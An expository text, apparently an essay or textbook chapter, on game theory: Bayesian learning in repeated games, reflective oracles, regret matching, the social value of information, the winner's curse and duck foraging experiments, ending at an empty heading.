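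Suppose Ann gives probability 1/2 to Bob never defecting first, 1/4 to his planning to defect in round 1, 1/8 to round 2, and so on. A payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now. In the first round she can defect or wait one more round. Waiting lowers her payoff in the current round by 1, whatever Bob does. If Bob cooperates in both rounds, waiting raises her payoff in the next round by 2, because she can then exploit him instead of facing a defector. That gain is worth 1.8 now and has probability 5/8, so its expected value is 1.125, more than the 1 she loses. After a round of mutual cooperation the probability rises to 3/4, and it keeps rising, so waiting is always better than defecting and she never defects first.

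Ann's best response is therefore also on the list. If Bob has the same prior, they cooperate forever. Her probability that Bob will never be the first to defect rises from 0.5 to 0.97 after five rounds and 0.999 after ten.

If each player instead assigns prior probability 0.9 to the other planning to defect in round 10, and spreads the rest over the list as before, each does best to defect first, in round 9. Both do so, each surprised by the other, and keep defecting. Continued defection is also an equilibrium, but with half the payoff. Bayesian learning makes the players' forecasts agree with their behavior, but it does not lead them towards the better equilibrium.

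Whatever prior a player has over this list, one of her best responses is on it, so priors that give every strategy on the list positive probability have a grain of truth. But the list is short and contains no strategy that forgives a defection. If a player defects and her opponent forgives her, no strategy on the list fits what she observed.

### Priors that exclude the best response

Even a prior that leaves no strategy out cannot guarantee good forecasts. Nachbar (1996) points out in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that every method of forecasting a choice between left and right has an opponent that defeats it. The opponent goes left whenever the method gives left a probability of one half or less, and otherwise goes right, so the forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round. Ann must leave some strategies out without already knowing which one Bob will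 use.

Nachbar uses repeated matching pennies to show the difficulty. Ann wants the coins to match, and Bob wants them to differ. Each thinks that the other always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses a fair coin every time. The players would learn to forecast well against any of these three strategies, but none of the three is a best response to such beliefs. If Bob shows heads on the first day, Ann knows that he doesn't always show tails, so she does best to show heads from then on. Bob does best to show the opposite of whatever Ann showed first.

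Suppose both begin with heads. From the second day, Ann shows heads and Bob shows tails, so she loses every day. After the second day, she has seen him show both sides, which rules out the two constant strategies and leaves her certain that he is tossing a fair coin. She remains certain even after twenty tails in a row, a one-in-a-million run for a fair coin, because she has no other hypothesis left. She also has no reason to stop showing heads, since either side does equally well against a fair coin.

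Adding the missing strategies to the priors does not help, because the best response to the larger set is more complicated still. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003, a working version of a paper published in 2005) turns this into a general theorem, involving three conditions, about the sets of strategies that the players consider possible.

- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from these sets, each learns to forecast the other.
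- **Consistency.** Each player has a best response, or something very close to one, among the strategies that the other considers possible for her.
- **Diversity.** If a random strategy is in the set, so is some deterministic strategy that only takes acts to which the random one gives a reasonable probability. And if Ann might follow some deterministic rule, Bob might follow the same rule with the names of the acts changed.

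For a large class of games, no priors satisfy all three. If the players are impatient enough, the class includes every game in which neither player has an act that is at least as good as her other acts whatever her opponent does. For players of any patience, it includes games where the most a player can guarantee herself with a fixed act is less than the lowest payoff her opponent could hold her to if she could randomize. In matching pennies these two values are −1 and 0. The prisoner's dilemma is outside the class because defecting in a single round is always at least as good as cooperating.

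The proof constructs an "evil twin" for every deterministic strategy. In matching pennies, the twin of a strategy for Ann is a strategy for Bob that shows the opposite side every time. By diversity, Ann considers the twin possible, and by learnability, she would come to forecast it if Bob played it. She would then see that her own strategy would lose every round, and would abandon it. So it was never a best response to her beliefs. Randomising does not avoid the problem, because a random strategy is a best response only if each of the acts it mixes is one too. Some deterministic version of it would then also be a best response, which the twin argument has already ruled out.

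Limits on complexity illustrate the circularity. Suppose each player believes that the other's strategy has a memory of at most ten rounds, or fits into a program of a certain size. To exploit everything she might learn about such opponents, Ann needs a strategy that exceeds that limit. Bob does too, so each is wrong to believe that the other's strategy is within it. Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem, because the best response becomes more complex too.

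Nachbar allows that learning can succeed. Players who begin in a Nash equilibrium, each certain of the other's strategy, forecast perfectly and have no reason to change, but their priors are not diverse. He argues that a theory in which Bayesians always learn to play an equilibrium has to build part of the equilibrium into their priors. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that the first condition is too strong, because players need to be able to learn to forecast only best responses, not every strategy they consider possible. Under this weaker condition, rational players can learn an equilibrium in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

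### Prizes of private value

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, obtained a negative result without restricting the players' priors. Their players may use any learning rule based on observed moves, but they do not know each other's payoffs.

In their example, Ann and Bob play matching pennies every day for treats. If both show heads, Bob buys Ann an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If only Ann shows heads, she buys him a cola, and if only Bob does, she buys him a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes any of these. Suppose first that they care only about today's treat, and that after ten days Bob gives Ann's heads a probability of 0.127. He is willing to toss a coin only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him:

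0.127 × u(buying a cone) + 0.873 × u(eating chips) = 0.127 × u(drinking a cola) + 0.873 × u(buying a milkshake).

Ten days of matching pennies can go in 4^10 = 1,048,576 ways, so Bob's rule can produce at most that many forecasts. His tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that any of these forecasts leaves him exactly indifferent between heads and tails is zero. The same is true after any other number of days. Bob therefore never chooses at random, and neither does Ann, so on any given day each is certain to show a particular side. If both forecast well, each would nearly know which side the other was about to show, and whoever was going to lose would switch. At least one of them must therefore be forecasting badly.

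The general theorem also covers players who care about the future. It applies to a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to mix all their acts, and in which each payoff is changed by a small random amount once, before play begins. The players know the odds of these changes but see only their own payoffs. With probability one, play does not come close to equilibrium and at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of his forecasts does not shrink to zero.

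The proof is harder when players are patient, because they could follow elaborate plans that are predictable without randomising. Foster and Young show that if both players forecast well for long enough, neither can expect to gain much, since what one wins the other loses. A player who was nearly certain to show heads would give the other a chance to gain more. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, which requires a coincidence among their payoffs that has probability zero.

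Play may still look like equilibrium to an observer. In fictitious play, an old model of learning, each player forecasts the other's next move from the frequencies of their past moves and chooses a best response. In matching pennies with equal stakes, both players' long-run frequencies approach one half, as in the Nash equilibrium. Yet the rule determines which side each player shows in every round, unless both sides look equally good, while the other player forecasts that choice as nearly random.

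The argument relies on exact maximisation: Bob must choose heads even if it is better by only a millionth of a chip. It would not apply to a player who randomised whenever two acts were nearly equal, though she would no longer be strictly maximising expected utility. The theorem is more troubling for the ideal of perfect rationality than for real players, who cannot detect such small differences.

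### An oracle that every player consults

The same circularity arises in another form when two computer programs each find their best move by running the other. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed an imaginary device, called a reflective oracle, that breaks the loop. It answers questions of the form "Is this program's probability of printing heads greater than p?" The answer must be yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The programs in these questions may themselves consult the oracle.

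A program can query an oracle about whether its own probability of printing heads is greater than one half, then print tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Either answer, given with certainty, would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program prints heads exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability is exactly one half. This is the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, with the program playing against a prediction of itself. A fixed-point argument shows that some oracle gives consistent answers about all programs at once.

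Wyeth and colleagues use this device to build a class of strategies that has the property Nachbar's sets lacked. The class consists of every strategy that a program can follow using coin tosses and the oracle, including all computable strategies. A player can use a weighted mixture of the whole class as her prior, and both the mixture and her best response to it are in the class. A program finds this response by querying the oracle about which of two acts has the higher expected value. If they are equal, the oracle's random answer determines the choice. Every player's prior therefore gives some probability to the strategies the others are using.

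In the first of two convergence results, the players know the game, repeat it forever as in Kalai and Lehrer's setting, and each choose a best response to the mixture. With probability one, their play resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium from some round onward. In matching pennies, very impatient players eventually show heads about half the time.

In the second setting, the players know neither the game nor, at first, that there are any other players. Bayesian maximisers can get stuck here, because a player who believes that an untried act may be disastrous never tries it, and so never learns otherwise. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random from her current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response tends to one, so the players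 reach approximate equilibrium, although they do not maximise expected utility at every step.

Neither result contradicts the impossibility theorems, because the oracle breaks an assumption of each. Nachbar required every random strategy to have a deterministic companion. The new class contains a strategy without one. In round t, this strategy queries the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite of what the answer predicts. Every deterministic program is on the list, so none can match this strategy in every round. Foster and Young drew payoffs from a continuous range, but this class is countable and cannot include arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the exact probabilities in the players' beliefs enough to make two acts equally good, a tie that Foster and Young ruled out.

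However, all the players have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The shared oracle is like the common prior in Aumann's theorem, since it coordinates the players' beliefs before the first round. Nachbar had argued that some such coordination would be necessary.

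The oracle is also unavailable in practice. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer, but there is never a point at which it can determine how close they are. For example, a program can guess whether another program will ever stop by answering "no" until that program stops and "yes" afterwards. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it is "no", nobody knows whether it is final. A player who has to move after a finite time can therefore use an approximation to the ideal strategy, but she has no general way to know its margin of error.

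Learning may also be slow. If Bob's strategy takes a program of 1,000 bits to describe, and the prior probability Ann gives a program halves with each extra bit of length, her total error is bounded by 1,000 bits. Within that bound, she could give even odds on 1,000 moves that were fixed in advance.

*Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism as another possible way round the problem. It allows a player to have partial models of the others. For example, Ann might believe that Bob shows heads on even days, but assign no probabilities for odd days and prepare for the worst on them. Her partial model can be true even if Bob's complete strategy is not one she could write down. But she is then no longer maximising an ordinary expected value.

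### When a choice is evidence about others

The Bayesian players discussed so far all treat their own choices as independent of what the others are choosing at the same moment. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Their "embedded" agents have beliefs about universes, each made up of the agent's own strategy and everything it interacts with, including other agents. An embedded agent therefore predicts its own acts along with everyone else's, which Levi thought nobody should do while deliberating. It can then treat its own act as evidence about what similar agents will do. Similar agents might include AI systems built from the same base model, or organisms that share genes.

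Suppose Ann is about to play the prisoner's dilemma above and considers four universes possible. She gives probability 0.45 to the one in which she and Bob both cooperate, 0.45 to the one in which both defect, and 0.05 to each of the two in which only one of them cooperates. Given that she cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 0.9, so cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Given that she defects, he defects with probability 0.9, so defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. She therefore cooperates. In general, if Bob makes the same choice as she does with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3 − 2q, so she cooperates when q is above 3/4.

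Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity in a universe by comparing its probability with the probability it would have if the agent's strategy and surroundings were independent. For the universe where both cooperate, this gives log₂(0.45/(0.5 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.85 bits, and the average over all four universes is 0.53 bits. If Ann gave each universe a probability of 0.25, the similarity would be zero. Bob would then be equally likely to cooperate whatever she did, so defecting would be worth 2 and cooperating 1.

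In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent best responds to its beliefs about the universe, including how its actions correlate with those of others, and these beliefs correctly predict the play that actually occurs. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium even without any threat of retaliation. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents whose priors have a grain of truth approach a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games. They also construct an alternative to the reflective oracle that supplies the grain of truth.

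If every agent's prior treats its own strategy as independent of its surroundings, embedded agents behave exactly like classical Bayesians. The equilibrium then reduces to a subjective Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses a best response to beliefs that fit everything she observes but may be wrong about what would happen after a move that nobody makes. The equilibrium does not reduce to this if the agents' prior favours simple universes. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so such a prior always gives some weight to the agents being similar.

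Cooperation of this kind can rest on a mistake. If Ann and Bob cooperate in every round, Ann never sees what would happen if she defected. Bob might have cooperated anyway out of kindness, but she can't learn this from her experience. Meulemans and colleagues define a stricter "embedded equilibrium", which uses the true similarities between agents instead of each agent's beliefs about them, but they prove convergence to it only under further conditions.

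The theorems also don't settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem. Someone who treats the other player's choice as fixed will defect even against an exact copy of herself, while embedded agents follow Jeffrey's rule. The theorems show how agents who follow that rule end up playing, given suitable priors, but not that agents ought to follow it.

### Regret instead of prediction

Players can also learn without any theory of how the others think. In 2000 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published a simple rule called regret matching. After each round, a player looks back at all the rounds in which she took the act she just took. She works out how much more she would have earned by replacing it with another act in all of those rounds, with everyone else's moves unchanged. If the other act would have earned more, she switches to it in the next round with a probability proportional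 to the difference. Otherwise she repeats her last act.

Suppose Ann and Bob have played 100 rounds of Chicken with the payoffs used earlier. Both swerved 50 times, Ann alone swerved 20 times, Bob alone swerved 20 times, and they crashed 10 times. In the 70 rounds in which Ann swerved, she earned 50 × 6 + 20 × 2 = 340, but going straight would have earned her 50 × 7 = 350. Her regret is 10, or 0.1 per round, so after swerving she has a small chance of going straight next time. In the 30 rounds in which she went straight, she earned 140, and swerving would have earned the same, so she has no regret about those rounds.

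Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if everyone follows this rule, the regrets shrink to zero and the frequencies of the joint outcomes approach the set of correlated equilibria. Zero regret and correlated equilibrium are the same condition. Ann has no regret about swerving if, on average over the rounds in which she swerved, going straight would have been no better. Under the same condition, she would obey a mediator who privately told her to swerve. The players' shared history replaces the mediator, and nobody needs a common prior or even knowledge of the other players' payoffs.

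Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra had shown in 1997 that when all players choose best responses to calibrated forecasts, the frequencies of their combined choices also approach the set of correlated equilibria. A forecaster is calibrated if heads comes up in about 70% of the rounds in which she gave it a 70% chance, and likewise for every other percentage. Nachbar's contrary opponent can make any forecasting rule wrong in every round, but Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises can stay calibrated against anyone. Calibration is easier to achieve than correct prediction in every round. If Bob alternates between heads and tails, a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, although Ann could win every round by noticing the pattern.

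These results concern long-run averages and don't show that play settles down or which correlated equilibrium it approaches. Nash equilibrium is harder to reach. Hart and Mas-Colell later proved that no learning rule with limited memory that ignores the other players' payoffs reaches it in every game.

Regret is also a poor guide when other players retaliate, because it is calculated with their moves held fixed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by this calculation, defecting would have earned a player 1 more in every round in which she cooperated. Two players who follow Hart and Mas-Colell's rule therefore end up defecting almost all the time, for a payoff of 1 each. The two Bayesians who began by giving each other an even chance of never being the first to defect get 2 each, because they take into account how defecting would lower their later payoffs.

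## What changes with several deciders, and when one-person optimisation is enough

For someone maximising expected value alone, it can be proved that free information can't hurt and that tossing a coin can't improve a decision. Like regret matching, both rules can fail when other people respond.

### Free information

If the walker ignores her barometer, she takes the umbrella and gets 5. If she reads it first, it rises with probability 0.4, and she then leaves the umbrella at home for an expected utility of 7. If it doesn't rise, the probability of rain goes up to 0.8, so she takes the umbrella and gets 5. Reading the barometer first therefore gives an expected utility of 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.8.

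The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers a maximiser's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let f(j, k) be the probability of evidence k times the expected utility of act j given that evidence. Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each k, while someone who doesn't look has to choose one act for all of them. The theorem is then

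sum over k of [max over j of f(j, k)] ≥ max over j of [sum over k of f(j, k)].

The two sides are equal only if some act is best whatever the evidence is. The idea is older than Good's proof. Frank Ramsey had a similar result in an unpublished note, Savage proved one in 1954, and Torsell traces a closely related argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. But Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who will say only that the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.7.

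The proof also assumes that looking does not change the results of any act. After reading the barometer, the walker can still do whatever she would have done without reading it, with the same results, but this may not be true when other people are involved.

Suppose that one of two farmers will harvest 100 sacks of grain and the other none, with equal chances for each. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks she ends up with, so she dislikes risk. If they agree in advance to share, each gets 50 sacks, for a utility of √50 ≈ 7.07. But if a forecaster first announces who will have the harvest, that farmer has no reason to share. Each farmer's expected utility before the announcement is then 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The unlucky farmer gains nothing by ignoring the forecast, because the other has heard it too and still has no reason to share. Since 25 sacks for certain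 also give a utility of 5, each farmer would give up as many as 25 of her 50 sacks to prevent the announcement.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that a community of risk-averse traders would pay an outsider not to reveal the future before they trade. The forecast does the farmers no harm if they have already signed their agreement. A forecast that came before any agreement could still benefit them if it helped the lucky farmer grow a larger crop, but she would have to harvest more than 200 sacks, twice the original amount, before the two of them were better off.

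Hirshleifer gives a numerical example in which a trader gains from information he learns secretly but would gain nothing if everyone learned it. Each of many identical traders has 100 units of corn now. Next year each will have 200 units with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4, and they can trade claims that pay out only in a good year or only in a bad one. A trader who secretly learns that the year will be good sells his claims to bad-year corn, which nobody else knows to be worthless, and ends up with 333 units instead of 200. The prospect of such secret knowledge raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns the same thing at once, nobody will buy the worthless claims, so all the traders keep the corn they started with and expected utility stays at 9.54. Good's theorem applies to the secretive trader because nobody reacts to what he knows, but his gain comes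 at the other traders' expense.

### News that everyone hears

Public information can also do harm when people give it too much weight. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models a large population in which each person chooses a number. She wants it to be close to both the true state of the economy and the numbers the others choose, much as an investor wants to value a company correctly but also to guess what other investors will think of it. The contest to guess others' choices is zero-sum, so only accuracy matters for the population as a whole. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private signal with an independent error.

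The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let the public signal have precision α and each private signal precision β. Someone who cared only about accuracy would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, someone who also wants to match the others gives it a weight of α/(α + (1 − r)β), where r is the importance she places on matching. The public signal gets extra weight because it also helps her predict what the others will choose. This table uses r = 3/4 and β = 1.

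| Precision of public signal | Weight for accuracy alone | Weight in equilibrium | Mean squared error, accuracy weights | Mean squared error, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

A weak public signal makes this population less accurate than it would be with no public signal, even though everyone understands how noisy the signal is and responds optimally to everyone else.

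Many readers took the result as an argument for secretive central banks. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model supports openness. A small increase in the public signal's precision does harm only if r is above 1/2 and the public signal is less than one-eighth as precise as a private one, and for most values of r the limit is lower still. He thought it extremely unlikely that central banks' signals were so poor, because they spend far more on studying the economy than any private trader does. When the two signals are equally precise, people are better off with the public one than without it.

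Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions but added two qualifications. A public signal is better than none only if its precision exceeds 2r − 1 times that of a private signal, which is demanding when r is close to 1. They also gave an example in which public and private signals share some errors. A central bank can then do better by publishing a less precise estimate whose errors are independent of everyone else's.

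Later models give mixed results. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, find a stronger case for Morris and Shin's conclusion when the central bank also acts on the economy directly. Angeletos and his co-authors find that in a business-cycle model more precise information usually helps, though it can hurt when the main disturbances are to firms' markups. Svensson seems to have the stronger argument about central banks. But nobody in the exchange argues from Good's theorem that a free forecast must be good for a group because it would be good for each member alone.

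### When a coin helps

A lone expected-value maximiser never gains by randomising, because the expected value of a mixture of acts is the weighted average of the acts' expected values. Randomising becomes useful when someone else can predict her choice.

Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors each night. The rich door leads to goods worth 3, and the poor door to goods worth 1. A burglar tries one door and gets what is behind it unless the guard is there. If the guard always watches the rich door, the burglar learns to use the poor one, and the guard loses 1 every night. If she always watches the poor door, she loses 3. But if she watches the rich door with probability 3/4 and the poor door otherwise, the burglar can expect 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 from the rich door and 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 from the poor one. Her expected loss is then 0.75, less than she would lose with either fixed choice once the burglar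 had learned her habits.

Randomising helps the guard only by changing what the burglar can predict. If he ignores her habits and picks a door by tossing a fair coin, she loses 0.5 a night by always watching the rich door and still loses 0.75 by randomising. The theorem against randomising assumes that the probabilities of his choices do not depend on how she chooses, and a burglar who studies her habits breaks that assumption. She could still treat this as a one-person problem by comparing rules for choosing doors, rather than individual doors, and including his response to each rule in that rule's expected value.

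### What an accepted offer reveals

Understanding what other people's choices reveal is sometimes harder than responding to them. *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (Samuelson and Bazerman, 1984) describes a takeover problem in which a buyer can make a single offer for a firm. The firm is worth v to its owner, who knows v, and 1.5v to the buyer, who knows only that v is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The owner accepts any offer of at least v.

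An offer of 60 has an expected loss of 9. The owner accepts it only if v is 60 or less. Firms in that range are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to the buyer, so she loses an average of 15 when her offer succeeds, which happens 60% of the time. If she ignored the owner's decision and used the average for all firms, which is 50 to the owner and 75 to her, she would wrongly expect a profit of 15. In general, an offer of B succeeds with probability B/100 and then loses B/4 on average, so the expected loss is B²/400 and the best offer is zero.

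A buyer who uses Bayes' rule will avoid this mistake without looking for an equilibrium. She only needs to realise that the owner will not sell at a loss, and work out the firm's value given that he has accepted. The buyer who offers 60 may also be maximising expected value correctly, but she uses the wrong probabilities because she averages over all firms instead of the ones she could buy.

Economists call a player "cursed" if she knows how often others will take each action but neglects what their choices reveal about what they know. A fully cursed buyer realises that an offer of B succeeds with probability B/100, but she values the firm at 75 whether or not the owner accepts. She maximises (B/100) × (75 − B), so she offers 37.5. She expects to gain about 14 but loses about 3.5 on average.

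Reasoning further about how others reason may not correct this. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) gives an example in which conditions for a venture are good with probability 3/4. One player sees the conditions and joins if they are good but stays out if they are bad. A second player can't see them. She gets 1 from joining if the first player also joins. If she joins alone, she gets −1 in good conditions and −5 in bad ones. Since she would be alone only in bad conditions, joining is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −0.5. A cursed player correctly predicts how often the first player joins, but she values joining alone at 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × (−5) = −2. Joining therefore seems to be worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = 0.25, so she joins, even if it is common knowledge how both players reason.

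A poor model of the other party only partly explains why such players bid too much. In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2009) removed the owner from the takeover problem. Participants made a bid and then picked one of 100 face-down cards with values from 0 to 99. If the bid was at least the card's value, they paid the bid and received 1.5 times the value. The best bid was still zero, but average bids ranged from 29 to 39 across sessions. When Charness and Levin presented a simpler version, with only two possible values, as a choice between plain lotteries, about 80% of people chose correctly. Many people apparently have trouble imagining what they would learn from a successful bid, whether or not they face another person.

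In auctions, the same mistake is called the "winner's curse". If an object is worth the same to everyone, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. Thaler (1988) describes an experiment in which people bid for jars worth $8. Their estimates were too low, averaging $5.13, yet the winning bids averaged $10.01. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that winners that ran on language models lost money on average in every sealed-bid auction of this kind in which the winner paid her own bid. A bidder who beats six rivals is likely to have overestimated by more than one who beats three, and the average loss was 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven.

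The takeover problem is another case in which free information does harm, this time to the person who has it. If neither side knew v, the owner would value the firm at 50 and the buyer at 75, and a price of 60 would leave them better off by 10 and 15 on average. When the owner knows v and the buyer knows that he does, she offers nothing and the expected gain of 25 is lost, so the owner would be better off if he could prove that he didn't know v.

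### When a one-person model is enough

A player can ignore what others will do if one act is best whatever they do. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to Ann. If the best rival bid is 80, she earns 20 with any bid above that. If it is 95, a bid of 90 would miss a profit of 5, and if it is 105, a bid of 110 would win at a loss of 5. A bid of 100 never does worse than any other, so she needs no beliefs about her rivals. She does need them if her rivals know something about what the painting is worth to her, such as what it would fetch at resale, because winning is then again evidence that it is worth less than she thought.

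The condition can also fail when the game is repeated, because defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may no longer be best once the other player can retaliate. It can fail too when a player treats their own choice as evidence about the other player's.

A player also doesn't need beliefs about the opponent to guarantee an expected result in a two-player zero-sum game. If the guard watches the rich door three-quarters of the time, her expected loss is at most 0.75 whatever the burglar does. If he tries the rich door a quarter of the time, his expected gain is at least 0.75 whatever she does. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many acts has a value, which is an expected payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding. When the burglar is predictable, the guard can lose more by playing safe than she needs to, as she does against the one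 who tosses a coin.

A guarantee is much less useful when the players' interests partly coincide. In the game of Chicken used earlier, a driver who plans for the worst assumes that the other driver would crash his own car to hurt her. She therefore swerves, which guarantees her only 2, while the mediator's simple plan gives each driver an average of 5.

In other situations a player needs to forecast what the others will do, but she can do this as she would forecast the weather, provided their behaviour is stable and does not respond to hers. The guard who knows that the burglar tosses a coin to choose a door should watch the rich door every night, and she needs no theory of his motives. If he notices and starts going to the poor door, her loss doubles from 0.5 to 1. She therefore has to keep checking that his behaviour is stable, particularly if her own success gives him a reason to change.

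She also needs a record of what the firms were worth when their owners accepted. The cursed buyer may know from thousands of past sales exactly how often owners accept each offer, and still lose money. If she also knew what those firms were worth, she could bid correctly without thinking about the owners' reasoning.

A one-person model can be nearly exact for a very large crowd, even if the crowd's members respond to one another. Each of the 1,000 drivers adds only 0.02 minutes to the trip of every other driver on her road, so she can take the traffic as given. In a small group, it is a mistake to ignore one's own effect on the others. When the flock of ten is split seven at the rich patch and three at the poor one, the ducks at the poor patch eat more. A duck that moved there for that reason would get 12.5% less food than before. With 1,000 ducks split 667 to 333, the same move would leave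 her with about 0.15% less.

Even when each person has little influence on the total, one-person optimisation is enough only if the total is also predictable. Suppose each of the 1,000 drivers independently takes the highway with probability 0.45. The number on the highway will usually be within about 16 of 450, which changes the trip by roughly 20 seconds. Now suppose they all follow one shared recommendation, which is "highway" with probability 0.45. No driver has more influence than before, and the average number on the highway is still 450. But the actual number is always 0 or 1,000, so the total is as uncertain as a single person's choice. Everyone's trip then takes an hour or more, instead of an average of 51 minutes.

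A correct forecast can cause the same trouble. Suppose 450 drivers normally take the highway and 550 the back road. On a dry morning with the usual traffic, the highway takes 39 minutes and the back road 51. If one back-road driver has the forecast and switches, she saves 12 minutes. If 300 have it and switch, both roads take 45 minutes, so they save 6 minutes each and nobody left on the back road would gain by following them. If all 550 switch, the highway takes 50 minutes and the back road, now empty, would take 40. In all three cases the forecast is right and each driver who follows it makes the same calculation, but the result depends on how many others follow it too. The El Farol problem, about a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded, has the same structure.

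Averaging many people's estimates does not reduce an error they all share. Morris and Shin consider a group whose average choice should be as close as possible to the truth. Suppose that 100 people each have a private estimate with an independent error, and that all of them also see one public estimate of the same precision. Each person's own best guess weights the two equally. But the private errors mostly cancel in the average and the public error does not, so the average would be most accurate if everyone gave the public estimate a weight of about 1%. With equal weights, the average's mean squared error is about 25 times as large.

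People who want to avoid the crowd have some incentive to correct this themselves. Morris and Shin find that people rely more on their private signals in a variant where each person prefers to move away from the average choice. If the signals are equally precise and each person shifts her choice down by one unit for every unit she expects the average to rise, the public signal's share of the total weight falls from a half to a third. Drivers whose only source of information is the same app have no private signal to rely on.

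## Experiments with animals and people

In the models so far, ducks and drivers spread out until none can gain by moving. Real ducks come close to this, and so do groups of people playing for money, although individuals' choices often look nothing like an equilibrium. Other experiments compare the price people put on a gamble that depends on someone else's decision with the price they put on a lottery.

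### Bread on a pond

In *Competitive Foraging in Mallards*, Harper (1982) reports an experiment on 33 free-living ducks on a lake in Cambridge's botanic garden. Two people threw bread at regular intervals, each aiming at one of two fixed points on the water 20 metres apart. In 24 trials, one site received twice as much bread as the other. If all the ducks are equally good at getting bread, the ideal free distribution puts 22 at the richer site and 11 at the poorer one. From about 80 seconds onward, the average number at the poorer site did not differ significantly from 11. In individual trials, the number there settled at between 8 and 13.

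Very few of the ducks had eaten anything by then, so they can't have been comparing what they got at each site. Harper suspected they judged the sites by how often bread hit the water. In 14 other trials, bread landed equally often at both sites, but the pieces at one site were twice as heavy. The flock divided evenly at first and took more than six minutes to reach the two-to-one split. The ducks seem to rely at first on a cue they can detect from a distance and adjust later, perhaps after trying both sites.

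The theory also predicts that every duck eats the same amount, but the ducks' shares were very unequal. In 11 trials that Harper ran with all the bread at one site, six of the 33 birds ate 59% of the 1,204 pieces. Each of the six took at least 8%, while the other 27 averaged about 1.5%. An equal share would have been 3%. The same six ranked highest in the pecking order that Harper had worked out from fights away from food. The flock as a whole still divided as the theory predicts, even though one of the theory's main assumptions was false.

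### Does each duck match?

Harper also tested whether individual ducks use probability matching, which here means choosing the richer site two times in three. He thought this rule was a quick and fairly good way to decide. If all 33 ducks follow it independently, the number at the poorer site in each trial should follow a binomial distribution, averaging 11 and falling between 9 and 13 in about two-thirds of trials.

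He compared this prediction with 113 trials at a ratio of two to one. The November and January results fitted it, though the November numbers bunched around 11 slightly more than predicted. The December results did not fit. Four of the six dominant ducks had begun feeding as a group, doing so in 33 of that month's 35 trials, and the other ducks avoided them. The flock at the poorer site averaged 9.3 birds when the four were there and 14.0 when they were at the richer site. The ducks were responding to which other ducks were present as well as to the bread, so their choices were not independent.

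The two months that fitted are weaker evidence for matching than they seem, because a flock in which no duck matches could produce similar counts. Suppose that 11 of the 33 ducks always go to the richer site and the other 22 choose by tossing a fair coin. The poorer site would still get 11 ducks on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 instead of the 2.7 that matching predicts. About 40 trials a month are too few to tell these standard deviations apart reliably.

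His argument that the rule benefits the duck also has a gap. As he points out, a duck that matches does better in a randomly scattered flock than one that chooses at random, but a duck that always goes to the richer site does better still. If the other 32 ducks split evenly, a duck at the richer site gets 2/17 of a unit of bread, where a unit is what the poorer site receives. A matching duck averages 5/51, which is a sixth less. As the forager calculation showed, a matching duck could do better with another rule unless the flock is large and the others already match.

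### Too few at the better place

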